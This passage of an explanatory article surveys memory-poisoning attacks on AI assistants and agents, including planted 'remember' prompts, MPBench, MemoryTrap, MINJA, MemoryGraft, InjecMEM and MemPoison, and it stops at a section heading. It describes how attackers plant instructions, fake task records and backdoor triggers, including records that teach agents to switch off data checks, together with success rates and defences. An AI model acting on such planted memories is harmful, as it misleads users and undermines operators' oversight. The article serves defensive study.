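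On unrelated questions, the assistants retrieved the planted memory only 3% to 8% of the time and used it in at most 6% of the conversations where it was present. These low rates offer little reassurance about promotional links, because a company selling accounting software only needs to influence questions about accounting software.

These rates don't transfer directly to the buttons, because the optimised text was built to overcome a model's tendency not to follow instructions in a document, whereas the buttons put a plain request in the user's input field. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), which tested plain wordings, ChatGPT saved the entry every time for "remember that", 60% of the time for "keep in mind that" and 40% for "don't forget that". Gemini saved it every time for all three, though it asked for confirmation more often.

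Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the planted memories, and Kimi saved 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results don't give a typical success rate. They show that attackers could still plant memories through a document in 2026.

### Whose request is it?

A common way to protect assistants is to have them follow the user's instructions and treat everything else as data. If the model obeyed this rule reliably, it would stop SpAIware, whose instruction sits in a web page or document. The rule would not stop the promotional prompt, because that prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it.

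Pulipaka and colleagues tested system prompts that told models not to form memories from instructions in outside content, then checked that two of these defences still let users save things by asking directly. A promotional prompt looks just like such a request, so a defence that passes this check will probably let it through.

The existing categories don't give an assistant a way to tell a planted request from a real one either. Microsoft classifies the buttons both as prompt injection and as malicious links that a user opens, and assigns them to AML.T0080, the ATLAS entry for poisoning an agent's context. MITRE's definition of the memory variant describes the result well, since it covers entries that promote an adversary's hidden agenda, whether the injection is direct or indirect.

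Some readers might want the entry, and a button labelled "Summarise this and make us a preferred source" would give them a fair choice. The deception comes from a misleading button label, which the assistant never receives because the link passes on only the prompt.

The login identifies the user who clicked the link, but someone else wrote the prompt. The assistant's software can, however, tell whether text came from a link or from the keyboard. It could record that source with the prompt and refuse to save anything until the user has typed a request of their own. Lin and colleagues similarly require authorization for memory writes.

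A broader rule would forbid memory writes once the assistant has read outside text. Many promotional prompts also ask the assistant to read an article, so the rule would block them, but only if it applied to the whole exchange. Otherwise, the assistant could save the entry before opening the article. The rule would also block a user's request to read an itinerary and remember the dates.

Even this rule can fail if the planted text triggers the save only after an ordinary message from the user, as some of the text planted on OpenClaw did. In June 2026, Microsoft described a scenario, drawn from reports by Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, in which that message comes days later in an unrelated conversation. By then, the write seems to follow from the user's message.

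The alternative is to distrust memory when the assistant reads it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) takes this approach in a mathematical model of SpAIware, where each new session loads the memory as untrusted text. One of its security proofs therefore holds whatever the memory contains. The model can't be used to assess the opposite policy of blocking risky writes and then trusting the memory. Distrusting every entry makes an ordinary assistant less useful, though, because users save preferences so that the assistant will act on them.

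### Asking the user before saving

If the assistant asks for confirmation before saving the entry, the user sees it when it is easiest to recognize as suspicious. Someone who just clicked for a summary is likely to wonder why they are being asked to save ProductivityHub as a preferred source.

An assistant that asked for approval before every save would have to ask often. In the donated ChatGPT histories, conversations with at least one saved memory had 2,050 saves in 22,971 turns, or about one every 11 turns. Most people would probably soon approve these requests without reading them. It would be more practical to ask only when the text came from a link or document, or when the entry names a company, website or contact.

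Some products save memories without asking the user for approval. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* describes a coding tool in which injected text could create a memory this way. Other products use a separate program to pick out memories after the conversation, which makes it awkward to ask for approval because the user may have left.

### Memory lists and expiry dates

ChatGPT and Copilot let users view and delete their saved memories. Microsoft advises deleting any that the user doesn't remember creating, but Dash, Wu and colleagues found that users hadn't explicitly asked for 96% of the memories they counted. The 65 participants with saved memories averaged about 32 each, and a user could easily mistake a planted preference for one of them.

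Users also have little reason to look for a poisoned memory when the assistant still does what they ask. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), agents followed a planted rule, completed the user's task and showed no anomaly in about 56% of the cases where the rule could apply. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that many users never open the settings.

A list of saved facts would be more useful if each entry showed its date and source, for example "saved on 29 January from a link on productivityhub.com". The user could then judge the entry without remembering the click.

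Expiry dates require less effort from users when a memory is saved. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler argues that companies should manage AI memory as strictly as passwords, with expiry dates, a record of origin and explicit authorization. If a saved preference for a source expired after 90 days, one careless click would do limited damage. But a regular reader of the same website could renew the entry by clicking again, and applying the limit to every memory would also erase the record of a food allergy. If the assistant sorted memories correctly, preferences for companies could expire quickly while medical facts stayed until the user removed them.

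### Scoring the risk of each entry

The security company Forcepoint proposed a more automatic check in August 2026. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, suggests storing each memory with its source and a risk score. The system would reject or quarantine high-scoring entries, mark them as untrusted or ask the user about them. Besides the reputation of the source, four signals raise the score:

| Signal | Points |
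| --- | --- |
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| A domain, contact or vendor the organisation hasn't met before | 30 |
| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as payment instructions | 20 |

A typical promotional prompt for an unfamiliar website would score 60, and a user's message saying "from now on, answer in French" would score 30, so a cut-off between the two would separate them. But a prompt for a well-known website that avoids the listed phrases could score 0, especially if the system records the source as the user. The check also has to run on the original wording, because once the assistant has rewritten the request as "the user prefers this site", it no longer contains the listed phrase.

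Faizan provides a short simulation but no error rates. Its scoring rules differ from the proposal's and can easily block harmless memories. An entry gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and another 25 if it contains a word such as "booking" or "support", and the simulated agent refuses to use anything that scores 50 or more. It would therefore reject an unconfirmed entry such as "prefers an aisle seat when booking". Faizan presents the code as an illustration, but any real version would need testing on ordinary memories as well as planted ones.

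TechRadar's more basic objection is that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats an entry that gets through. Faizan's proposal to recheck memories at retrieval would help somewhat, mainly when new information, such as a report about a fraudulent domain, has arrived since the memory was saved.

### Use outside the laboratory

Criminals don't seem to have adopted memory poisoning widely yet. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported in November that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, holds this view and says most demonstrations come from researchers. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits Microsoft's review, which found only legitimate businesses using the technique. His view may partly reflect how hard the attack is to notice, since a biased recommendation leaves no malware for an investigator to find.

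Organisations can at least look for the links. Microsoft has published queries that search emails, Teams messages and click records for an assistant's address together with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". These will flag some harmless prompts that ask for citations and miss promotional ones that use other words. A click also doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything.

For Microsoft 365 Copilot, an investigator can compare the clicks with the audit log, which records when a memory changes. Microsoft says Copilot now screens content for injected instructions before saving it and checks explicit memory writes against the user's intent. Microsoft doesn't give success rates for either measure. An employee who opened the link in a personal account with another assistant has to check that assistant's memory list themselves, because the employer's Copilot log doesn't cover it.

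## Agents that write their own notes and skills: OpenClaw, HERMES and Claude Code

A chat assistant mostly saves short facts about its user. Agents that run programs and edit files also keep notes about the machines and projects they work on, and some write their own skills. A false entry in one of these stores can make the agent download a program or hand over a password.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, writes its own notes. HERMES, from the company Nous Research, does the same and also turns finished tasks into skills. Dash and colleagues compared the two with MPBench, a benchmark they built to follow planted text from one session into the next. The attacker in MPBench can only put text in something the agent will read for an ordinary task, such as a web page, an email or a file, and can't open the memory files, change the system prompt or send messages as the user.

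### Four channels into memory

MPBench covers four write channels, which differ in what triggers a write and what decides its content.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something, anywhere in what the agent reads | The command |
| Standing policy | Any new text, which the model compares with a rule in the system prompt | The model's judgment of what the rule covers |
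| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to skill | A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a completed task | The model's judgment of which steps are worth repeating |

HERMES has all four channels, while OpenClaw lacks the last. If a user asks HERMES to turn a task into a skill, that counts as an explicit instruction. The experience channel covers skills that the agent writes unprompted.

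To use the explicit channel, an attacker puts an instruction containing "remember" or "from now on" in a document. The model may follow it as if the user had typed it.

OpenClaw's system prompt told the model to save relevant or important information, so the model had to decide what qualified. An attacker can exploit this standing policy with text that contains no command, such as a false company rule stated as fact or an invented record of a successful past task in the format the agent uses for its own records.

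During compaction, the model selects what seems important from the whole context, and the compaction prompt usually doesn't tell it to treat outside sources differently. Repetition can make a claim seem important, so the attacker states it at least three times, in different words and in different parts of a document. The attacker can also influence when compaction happens. If an agent compacts at 100,000 tokens and the session has reached 90,000, a 12,000-token document triggers compaction while the planted text is still in the context. In OpenClaw, the same document has two chances to reach memory because, according to the documentation, the software also runs a silent turn just before compaction that reminds the agent to save important context.

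For the experience channel, a file in MPBench describes how someone copied a data pipeline's code, fetched a configuration file from an address and started the pipeline successfully. The address belongs to the attacker. If HERMES saves this workflow as a skill, the skill includes the download, and later pipeline tasks fetch the attacker's file.

Dash and colleagues found that the agents typically had no separate check between the model's decision to save something and the file on disk.

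### Write and use rates on OpenClaw and HERMES

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each of five attacks and 240 for planted skills. It also has 2,997 harmless cases for measuring false alarms. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings. After each task, another language model checked whether the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory. The agent then received a question about a related subject in a new session, to test whether the entry changed its behaviour.

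Dash and colleagues report write and use rates but not end-to-end rates. The figures in the end-to-end columns are the product of those two rates for each attack, and the averages weight every attack equally.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: write | Use | End to end | HERMES: write | Use | End to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
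| Repeated claim | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |

HERMES faced one more attack than OpenClaw, but leaving out the planted skills barely changes its end-to-end average, which becomes 44%.

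HERMES saved planted text about twice as often as OpenClaw and acted on saved text nearly four times as often, so how the agents read their memory explains more of the gap than how they write it. HERMES always has its saved memory in the prompt, while Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as having to search for an entry. HERMES also has a looser rule about what to save, which shows most clearly in the write rates for plausible facts.

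The developers' documentation suggests that the contrast is less sharp. According to OpenClaw, its main memory file, MEMORY.md, loads at the start of a session. Daily notes normally load only through a search, but in May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the latest two days of notes also loaded automatically. A background process called dreaming, which is on by default, distils useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. A planted note could therefore start loading in every session some time after the attack, and MPBench's follow-up session could come too early to detect this.

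Dash and colleagues attribute part of HERMES's high write rate to a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, but Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes that number as a size limit. When memory is full, HERMES gets an error and has to shorten or delete entries before it can save a new one. If it already worked this way during the tests, the 85% write rate for repeated claims may be due more to ordinary saving than to compaction.

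MPBench also simplifies the attack, which affects both rates. The label marking planted text as untrusted in the email, Slack and web cases probably lowered the write rate. The follow-up question was always related to the planted entry, which raised the use rate. All the results come from one model released in 2025, so they are better evidence about the difference between the two designs than about how often an attack would work today.

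### Skills built around a bad step

On HERMES, planted skills were harder to store than false task records but had a higher use rate (62% compared with 35%). This fits Dash and colleagues' view that procedures are the more dangerous target.

HERMES also revises its skills as it uses them. Dash and colleagues argue that revision can entrench a bad step. A download that finishes without an error appears to work, and later steps may come to rely on the downloaded file, so removing the download would break the skill. This is plausible, but MPBench doesn't measure it because it has only one follow-up session.

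A reviewer may also struggle to tell where a step came from. Under Nous Research's *Skills System*, skills should contain general rules, without dates, quoted messages or accounts of the incidents behind them. This keeps skills short and reusable, but a reviewer who reads "fetch the configuration from this address" can't tell from the skill whether the user asked for that step or the agent copied it from a file.

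HERMES can also edit skills in folders it shares with other tools, unless the operator makes those folders read-only. One bad revision to a shared skill could reach several agents.

### Four detectors tested on memory writes

Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on the planted texts, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning. In the table, overt texts are the commands and repeated claims, and plausible texts are the false facts, task records and skills.

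| Detector | Parameters | Overt texts caught | Plausible texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 86 million | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 86 million | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 279 million | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
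| PromptArmor, adapted | 70 billion | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

All four detectors did worse on plausible texts, which often contain nothing unusual. For example, the notice about re-entering credentials is an attack if the company doesn't run the address in the notice, and even a larger model can't determine that from the text alone.

Retraining raised the share of plausible texts that PIGuard caught from 18% to 47%, but brought no meaningful improvement for PromptArmor. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining didn't meaningfully help, which understates the PIGuard result. After retraining, PIGuard did slightly better on these texts than a model about 800 times its size. Its false alarms would still be a nuisance in practice. If an agent read 1,000 harmless texts and one planted text, the retrained PIGuard would flag about 53 of the harmless ones and have roughly an even chance of catching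 the planted one.

According to Nous Research, HERMES now scans new entries for signs of prompt injection, stolen credentials and hidden characters. A scan for known patterns is likely to have the same trouble with plausible text.

### Checking each entry before the agent saves it

Dash and colleagues recommend checking memory writes instead of incoming text. Agents write to memory far less often than they read documents, and a checker can compare each proposed entry with what the agent has permission to store.

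Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested checks of this kind along with other defences. Their benchmark, published in July, has 1,227 hand-checked cases, which they ran on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacks come in three forms:

- A single record is harmful by itself, such as a false claim that a company's production service has moved to a new address.
- A split attack spreads the claim over several records. One mentions a second deployment environment, another says it is faster, and a third gives the attacker's address for it.
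- A dormant record matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy an outside address into the email that carries the month-end report.

The table gives end-to-end rates, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Single record | Split attack | Dormant record | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Prompt Guard, a prompt-injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
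| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model that judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

Without a defence, these attacks succeeded far more often than those on OpenClaw. One likely reason is that OpenClaw's model often declined to save the planted text, whereas MemPoison puts the text through a simpler memory pipeline. The combined defence cut their success rate by more than 80% and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. Checks on memory writes therefore look more useful than MPBench's detector results alone suggest, although no single check was enough.

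To show why split attacks are hard to catch, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and measured how much the response changed. If r is the response with all the records and r₋ᵢ is the response without record i, the influence of that record is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where d measures the difference between two responses. The interaction between two records is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

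where r₋ᵢⱼ is the response with both records removed. Suppose that d is 1 when removing records stops the attack and 0 when it doesn't. If the attack needs both the record that recommends the new environment and the one that gives its address, removing either stops it, and so does removing both. The interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Two records with unrelated effects would score 0. The average for split attacks was 0.18, so the records did depend on one another to some extent. A filter that reads one record at a time can't measure this, because the other records may not exist yet.

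Gao and colleagues also consider dormant records a blind spot, because the harm appears only later. Their example is less convincing, because an instruction to copy an outside address into financial emails is suspicious as soon as the agent proposes to save it, even if it won't take effect until month-end, weeks later. The language-model judge also did slightly better on dormant records than on split attacks.

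### How ordinary use changes the effect

A working agent may complete dozens of tasks after an attack, and each task can add something to its memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In most tests, the attacker acts only once, by planting text in one tool result during the first task, such as a request to transfer $10 or to praise a particular hotel.

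The researchers tested five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna. A-MEM links notes to one another, Graphiti builds a graph, Mem0 extracts facts, and Memora connects facts to the sessions they came from. Letta keeps searchable records and a core block that it supplies in every session.

When all the tasks came from one domain, plain planted text made the agent carry out the attacker's request in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model tuned the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%. In four of the systems, some form of the plain text reached memory in at least about 98% of runs, but the agents acted on it in only 14% to 24% of the later tasks for which they retrieved it.

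Loading an entry in every session does not fully explain HERMES's high use rate, because it guarantees only that the model receives the entry. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied planted content in every later task, but the agent carried out the request in only 15% of them.

In longer sequences that mixed the four domains, the effect faded over time for every system except Letta. Letta's rate stayed at around 15% of tasks after 30 sessions, probably because the planted text had reached the core block.

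Earlier harmless use also weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed sequences after filling the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: empty memory | With earlier conversations | Runs affected at least once: empty memory | With earlier conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25% | 13% |
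| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 45% |

The systems retrieved planted text less often when memory was full, because it competed with more entries. For Letta, the earlier conversations may have kept it out of the core block. The other systems were still vulnerable. On Memora, the attack affected only one in 19 later tasks, but it succeeded at least once in nearly half of the runs, and a single success, such as one bank transfer, may be enough for the attacker.

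Delaying the attack had less consistent effects. When the planted text arrived halfway through a single-domain sequence, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% on Letta but rose from 21% to 25% on Mem0.

Yang and colleagues didn't test HERMES, whose memory most resembles Letta's core block. According to Nous Research, its main memory file typically holds 8 to 15 entries, all of which load in every session. A planted entry would keep loading even as the agent gathered more notes, until the agent shortened or deleted it to make room. That could take a long time on a lightly used agent.

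Later tasks can also copy the planted text. If an agent retrieves the request, carries it out and saves a record of the task, it adds a second entry with the same request to memory. With the tuned texts, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content received at least one entry written or changed after the original attack. An operator who deleted only the original would leave these copies behind.

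### MemoryTrap: writing to Claude Code's memory files

All the attacks in these benchmarks use the agent's normal process for saving memories. Cisco researchers found a way to write directly to the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They named the attack MemoryTrap, reported it to Anthropic and published it after a fix.

It worked as follows:

1. The user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository from an untrusted source.
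2. Claude Code noticed that some packages were missing and offered to install them with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. The user agreed.
3. One package contained an installation script. Npm runs such scripts automatically, and this one ran with the user's own permissions.
4. The script overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changed a global setting so that another program ran before each prompt and added its output to the model's context.
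5. It edited the user's command-line settings to switch automatic memory back on at every launch, in case the user had turned it off.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code did so each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. Claude Code recommended putting it in a source file that the team would share, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning. Cisco demonstrated these attacks but gives no success rate over repeated trials.

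The attack used none of MPBench's four channels, because the model never initiated a save. Neither a stricter rule about what the agent may remember nor a filter on its memory tool would have prevented it.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50, but they still reach the model. *How Claude remembers your project*, from Anthropic, describes automatic memory as on by default, with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes loaded in every session as context instead of enforced configuration. The fix therefore gives the memory text less authority but doesn't stop a script from changing it. Cisco expects the fix to reduce the risk significantly but gives no before-and-after measurements. In the OWASP post, the Cisco researcher calls it the right fix for the attack path the team found.

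Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, since a hostile script with the user's permissions could steal keys or files without touching the agent's memory. But the memory files give the attacker an extra advantage, because a user who deletes the package and the repository may not think to check them, and a malware scanner is unlikely to flag a sentence of bad advice. In the interview with Help Net Security, Habler adds that a poisoned entry can pass to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task.

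### What an agent may save and who reviews it

Dash and colleagues' simplest recommendation is a narrow rule about what the agent may save unasked. By default, though, HERMES saves preferences, facts about the machine, corrections and completed work unasked, and a background review after the conversation can add more. An operator could limit unprompted saves to what the user has typed and basic facts about the machine, such as its operating system. A claim from a web page would then stay out of memory unless the user asked the agent to keep it. The agent would miss some useful facts, and the software would need to track where each piece of text came from.

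OpenClaw now does some of this by leaving memory files that it has recorded as untrusted out of the automatic context. A single untrusted write seems to be enough to exclude a whole file. This is cautious, but an attacker might use it to deprive an agent of the other notes in that file.

HERMES can also hold every write until the user approves it, though this option is off by default. Approval suits notes, which are short enough to read in full, but skills are longer and harder to review. Nous Research provides a one-line summary of each proposed change and a full comparison on request. A user who approves from the summary could easily miss an added download. Whoever reviews a skill should be able to judge its commands, as a reviewer of the company's code would, and should check new addresses and permissions first.

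HERMES checks skills from outside more strictly than skills it writes itself. It doesn't load skills from a downloaded repository until the user marks the repository as trusted, and it scans them again whenever they change. But HERMES could also read an ordinary file in that repository and write its own skill from it. With the default settings, a bad step in that file could then enter the skill library without anyone's approval.

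A practical rule is that the agent may use its memory as a source of information but never as permission to act. It could look up the command that deploys a project, but it couldn't rely on a note to skip a confirmation or contact an address that the operator hasn't approved. Even if the false notice about credentials reached memory, the agent couldn't send a password to the address in it. Banning instructions from memory altogether would be less practical, because many useful notes are instructions, such as a reminder to run the tests before saving a change. A ban also wouldn't keep out false facts.

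Ordinary software has to enforce that rule, since a model might not follow it. Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it regardless of the model's output. MemoryTrap altered the user's hook settings as well as the memory files, so the rules need to be stored where neither the agent nor a script running under the user's account can edit them. On company machines, administrators can do this for Claude Code with centrally managed settings, if developers don't routinely work with administrator rights.

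## Records of past tasks as examples: MINJA and MemoryGraft

Some agents keep whole task records instead of turning them into skills as HERMES does. When a new request arrives, the agent puts a few similar records in the prompt before it:

(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

Here q is the new request, each qᵢ is a past request and Rᵢ is the reasoning or actions that followed it. Language models tend to continue a pattern they have just seen, so the agent usually handles q the way it handled the examples.

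A bad record, like a planted skill, can therefore do wider damage than a false fact. For example, if a record shows the agent getting past a failing data check by switching the check off, it can affect every later task in which a check fails.

### AgentPoison and its need for write access

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on agents through their memory or knowledge base. A backdoor changes an agent's behaviour only when a certain trigger phrase appears. The attacker could add a few records directly to the store, knew the parameters of an embedding model and could insert the trigger into the victim's request. A search program chose the trigger's words so that any request containing them would be placed next to the planted records, in an otherwise empty part of the embedding space.

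They tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and EHRAgent, which answers questions about electronic health records by writing database code. In 81.2% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was a planted one. When this happened, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests.

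The last figure, 62.6%, is higher than the product of the first two (about 48%), so it must include harm that arose in other ways and is hard to attribute entirely to the planted records. With Llama 3, for example, EHRAgent chose the attacker's action in only 8% to 22% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the final effect appeared in 66% to 69% of all tests. The retrieval result is more reliable, and a single planted record still achieved 62% on average.

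### MINJA: the agent writes the bad record

In MINJA, the attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. They can only send requests and read the answers, which is much less access than being able to write to the store and insert a phrase into other people's requests.

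Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's record.
2. The agent accepts the claim, restates it as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B. It then saves the request and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the added claim removed. The agent retrieves the earlier record as an example and makes the same switch.
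4. After four or five rounds of shortening, the request is just an ordinary question about A, but the saved reasoning still goes to B.
5. A clinician asks about A. The agent retrieves these records because the requests look alike, and follows their reasoning to B's data.

The shortening matters because the agent looks for records whose requests are similar to the new one. A record whose request still contained the odd claim would match a clinician's question less well.

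Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent on two databases of real hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tested RAP, a shopping agent, in a simulated store with 1.18 million products, and a simple question-answering agent on MMLU exam questions. Each row below averages the results for nine pairs of a victim term and its replacement.

| Agent and data | Model | What the attack changes | Injection rate | Attack rate |
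| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | The medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | The answer's letter | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | The answer's letter | 100% | 68.9% |
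| Average | | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

The injection rate, which is close to a write rate, is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the harmful reasoning. The attack rate is the share of later questions containing the victim term for which the agent repeated that reasoning. Dong and colleagues measured it after the whole campaign, including any failed injections, so it is already an end-to-end rate and shouldn't be multiplied by the injection rate. It applies only when someone asks about the victim term, which the attacker can't control but can often predict.

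It also depends on the attacker sending a fairly large number of queries. The attacker used 10 or 15 questions per pair, each in several shortened versions, while other users made 30 or 50 ordinary requests. EHRAgent saves every task. If each version left a record, the attacker's 15 questions about a patient would have produced 75 records, more than all the other users combined.

Screening requests with GPT-4o worked only when the prompt described the specific attack. Prompted to look for claims that one item's data is stored under another, it caught 261 of 270 attack requests to EHRAgent but none of those to the other two agents. With a general prompt about potential risk, it caught some attack requests to each agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III requests.

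### MemoryGraft: ten records among 110

MINJA targets questions about a chosen patient or product. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) targets whole types of task, using no trigger phrase or victim term. Its planted records present shortcuts, such as marking a file as checked without checking its format, as past successes. Each record has labels like "validated" and "safe" and contains a request like those a data analyst would normally make.

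The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. For each request, it searched its memory once by keywords and once by embeddings and used the top three results from each search, so a planted record could be retrieved through either one.

The store held 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones. Over 12 test requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them planted. That is 47.9%, about five times the planted records' share of the store.

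This measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often, so MemoryGraft's rate of use can't be compared with MINJA's. They also wrote the 12 requests themselves, and several cover the same subjects as the planted records. A random sample of analysts' requests might retrieve far fewer of those records.

The route into memory is also demanding, because the agent has to run code that the attacker supplies in a document, such as a project's README file. That code builds the poisoned store. An attacker whose code runs on the machine could do other damage, as with MemoryTrap. MemoryGraft does show that a small set of plausible "successes" can take up a large share of the examples when it covers common tasks.

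### InjecMEM: 76.6% or 35.6%

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to one exchange. The attacker's message has two parts. The first contains many words that people often use about a topic, such as health, so that later questions on the topic retrieve the record. The second is a short string that makes the model give a fixed output. A search program tunes this string on many long, varied prompts, because the attacker can't know what else the agent will retrieve or where the record will appear in the prompt.

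InjecMEM's 76.6% success rate given retrieval comes from tests on a memory system called MemoryOS. The agent retrieved the record for 46.5% of questions on the topic, which accounts for the lower overall rate:

0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356

Most of the gap between 76.6% and 35.6% therefore comes from failed retrieval, which becomes more common over time. The agent retrieved the record for 61.4% of first questions after the attack, but for only 35.4% of the first 50. The 46.5% retrieval rate is the average over windows of one, ten and 50 questions. If the string kept working equally well once retrieved, the end-to-end rate over 50 questions would be about 27%. On another system, MemGPT, it was 18.1%.

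Tuning the string requires access to the parameters of the agent's model. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no effect on the 3- and 14-billion versions, though tuning on two sizes at once raised the success rate on the 14-billion version to 64.2%. The string worked almost as well on a fine-tuned copy of a model as on the original, so operators who run a fine-tuned copy of a public model are at greater risk.

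### Memories that rewrite what they save

InjecMEM is designed for systems that keep the original wording, but many systems don't. Mem0, for instance, extracts what seems important and rewrites it. In the process, it may drop a planted text's trigger as noise, save the trigger and the false claim as separate entries, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches. Gao and colleagues found that stores of intact records were the most vulnerable in their benchmark and that stores of extracted facts were more resistant.

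*MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, describes an attack that gets around this. The attack puts the trigger and the claim in one sentence in which each depends on the other, so that the system saves them together. It also tunes the trigger to look like a proper name, since models tend to copy names unchanged.

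They started with 2,000 ordinary entries and usually planted one through a single message. The table gives the range of success rates across a personal, a medical and a financial assistant.

| Attack | Text saved as written | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPoison, adapted | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

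MINJA does much worse here than in its own paper, even when the store saves text as written. This comparison probably doesn't suit MINJA, because it was built for a long campaign against one term. MemPoison's rates apply only to later questions that contain the trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or choosing a trigger that suits the user's habits, but the rates don't include the chance that either method works.

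They also typed a false medical recommendation into HERMES, presented as the user's own preference. It later changed the answers in every test with three of the models, in 71% of tests with GPT-5.4 and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had saved it only 20% of the time. In a different test, where a separate memory system saved the memories and Opus only answered, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. An operator who uses a cheap model to write memories and a strong one to answer may be better protected by swapping them.

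### When the store already holds legitimate records

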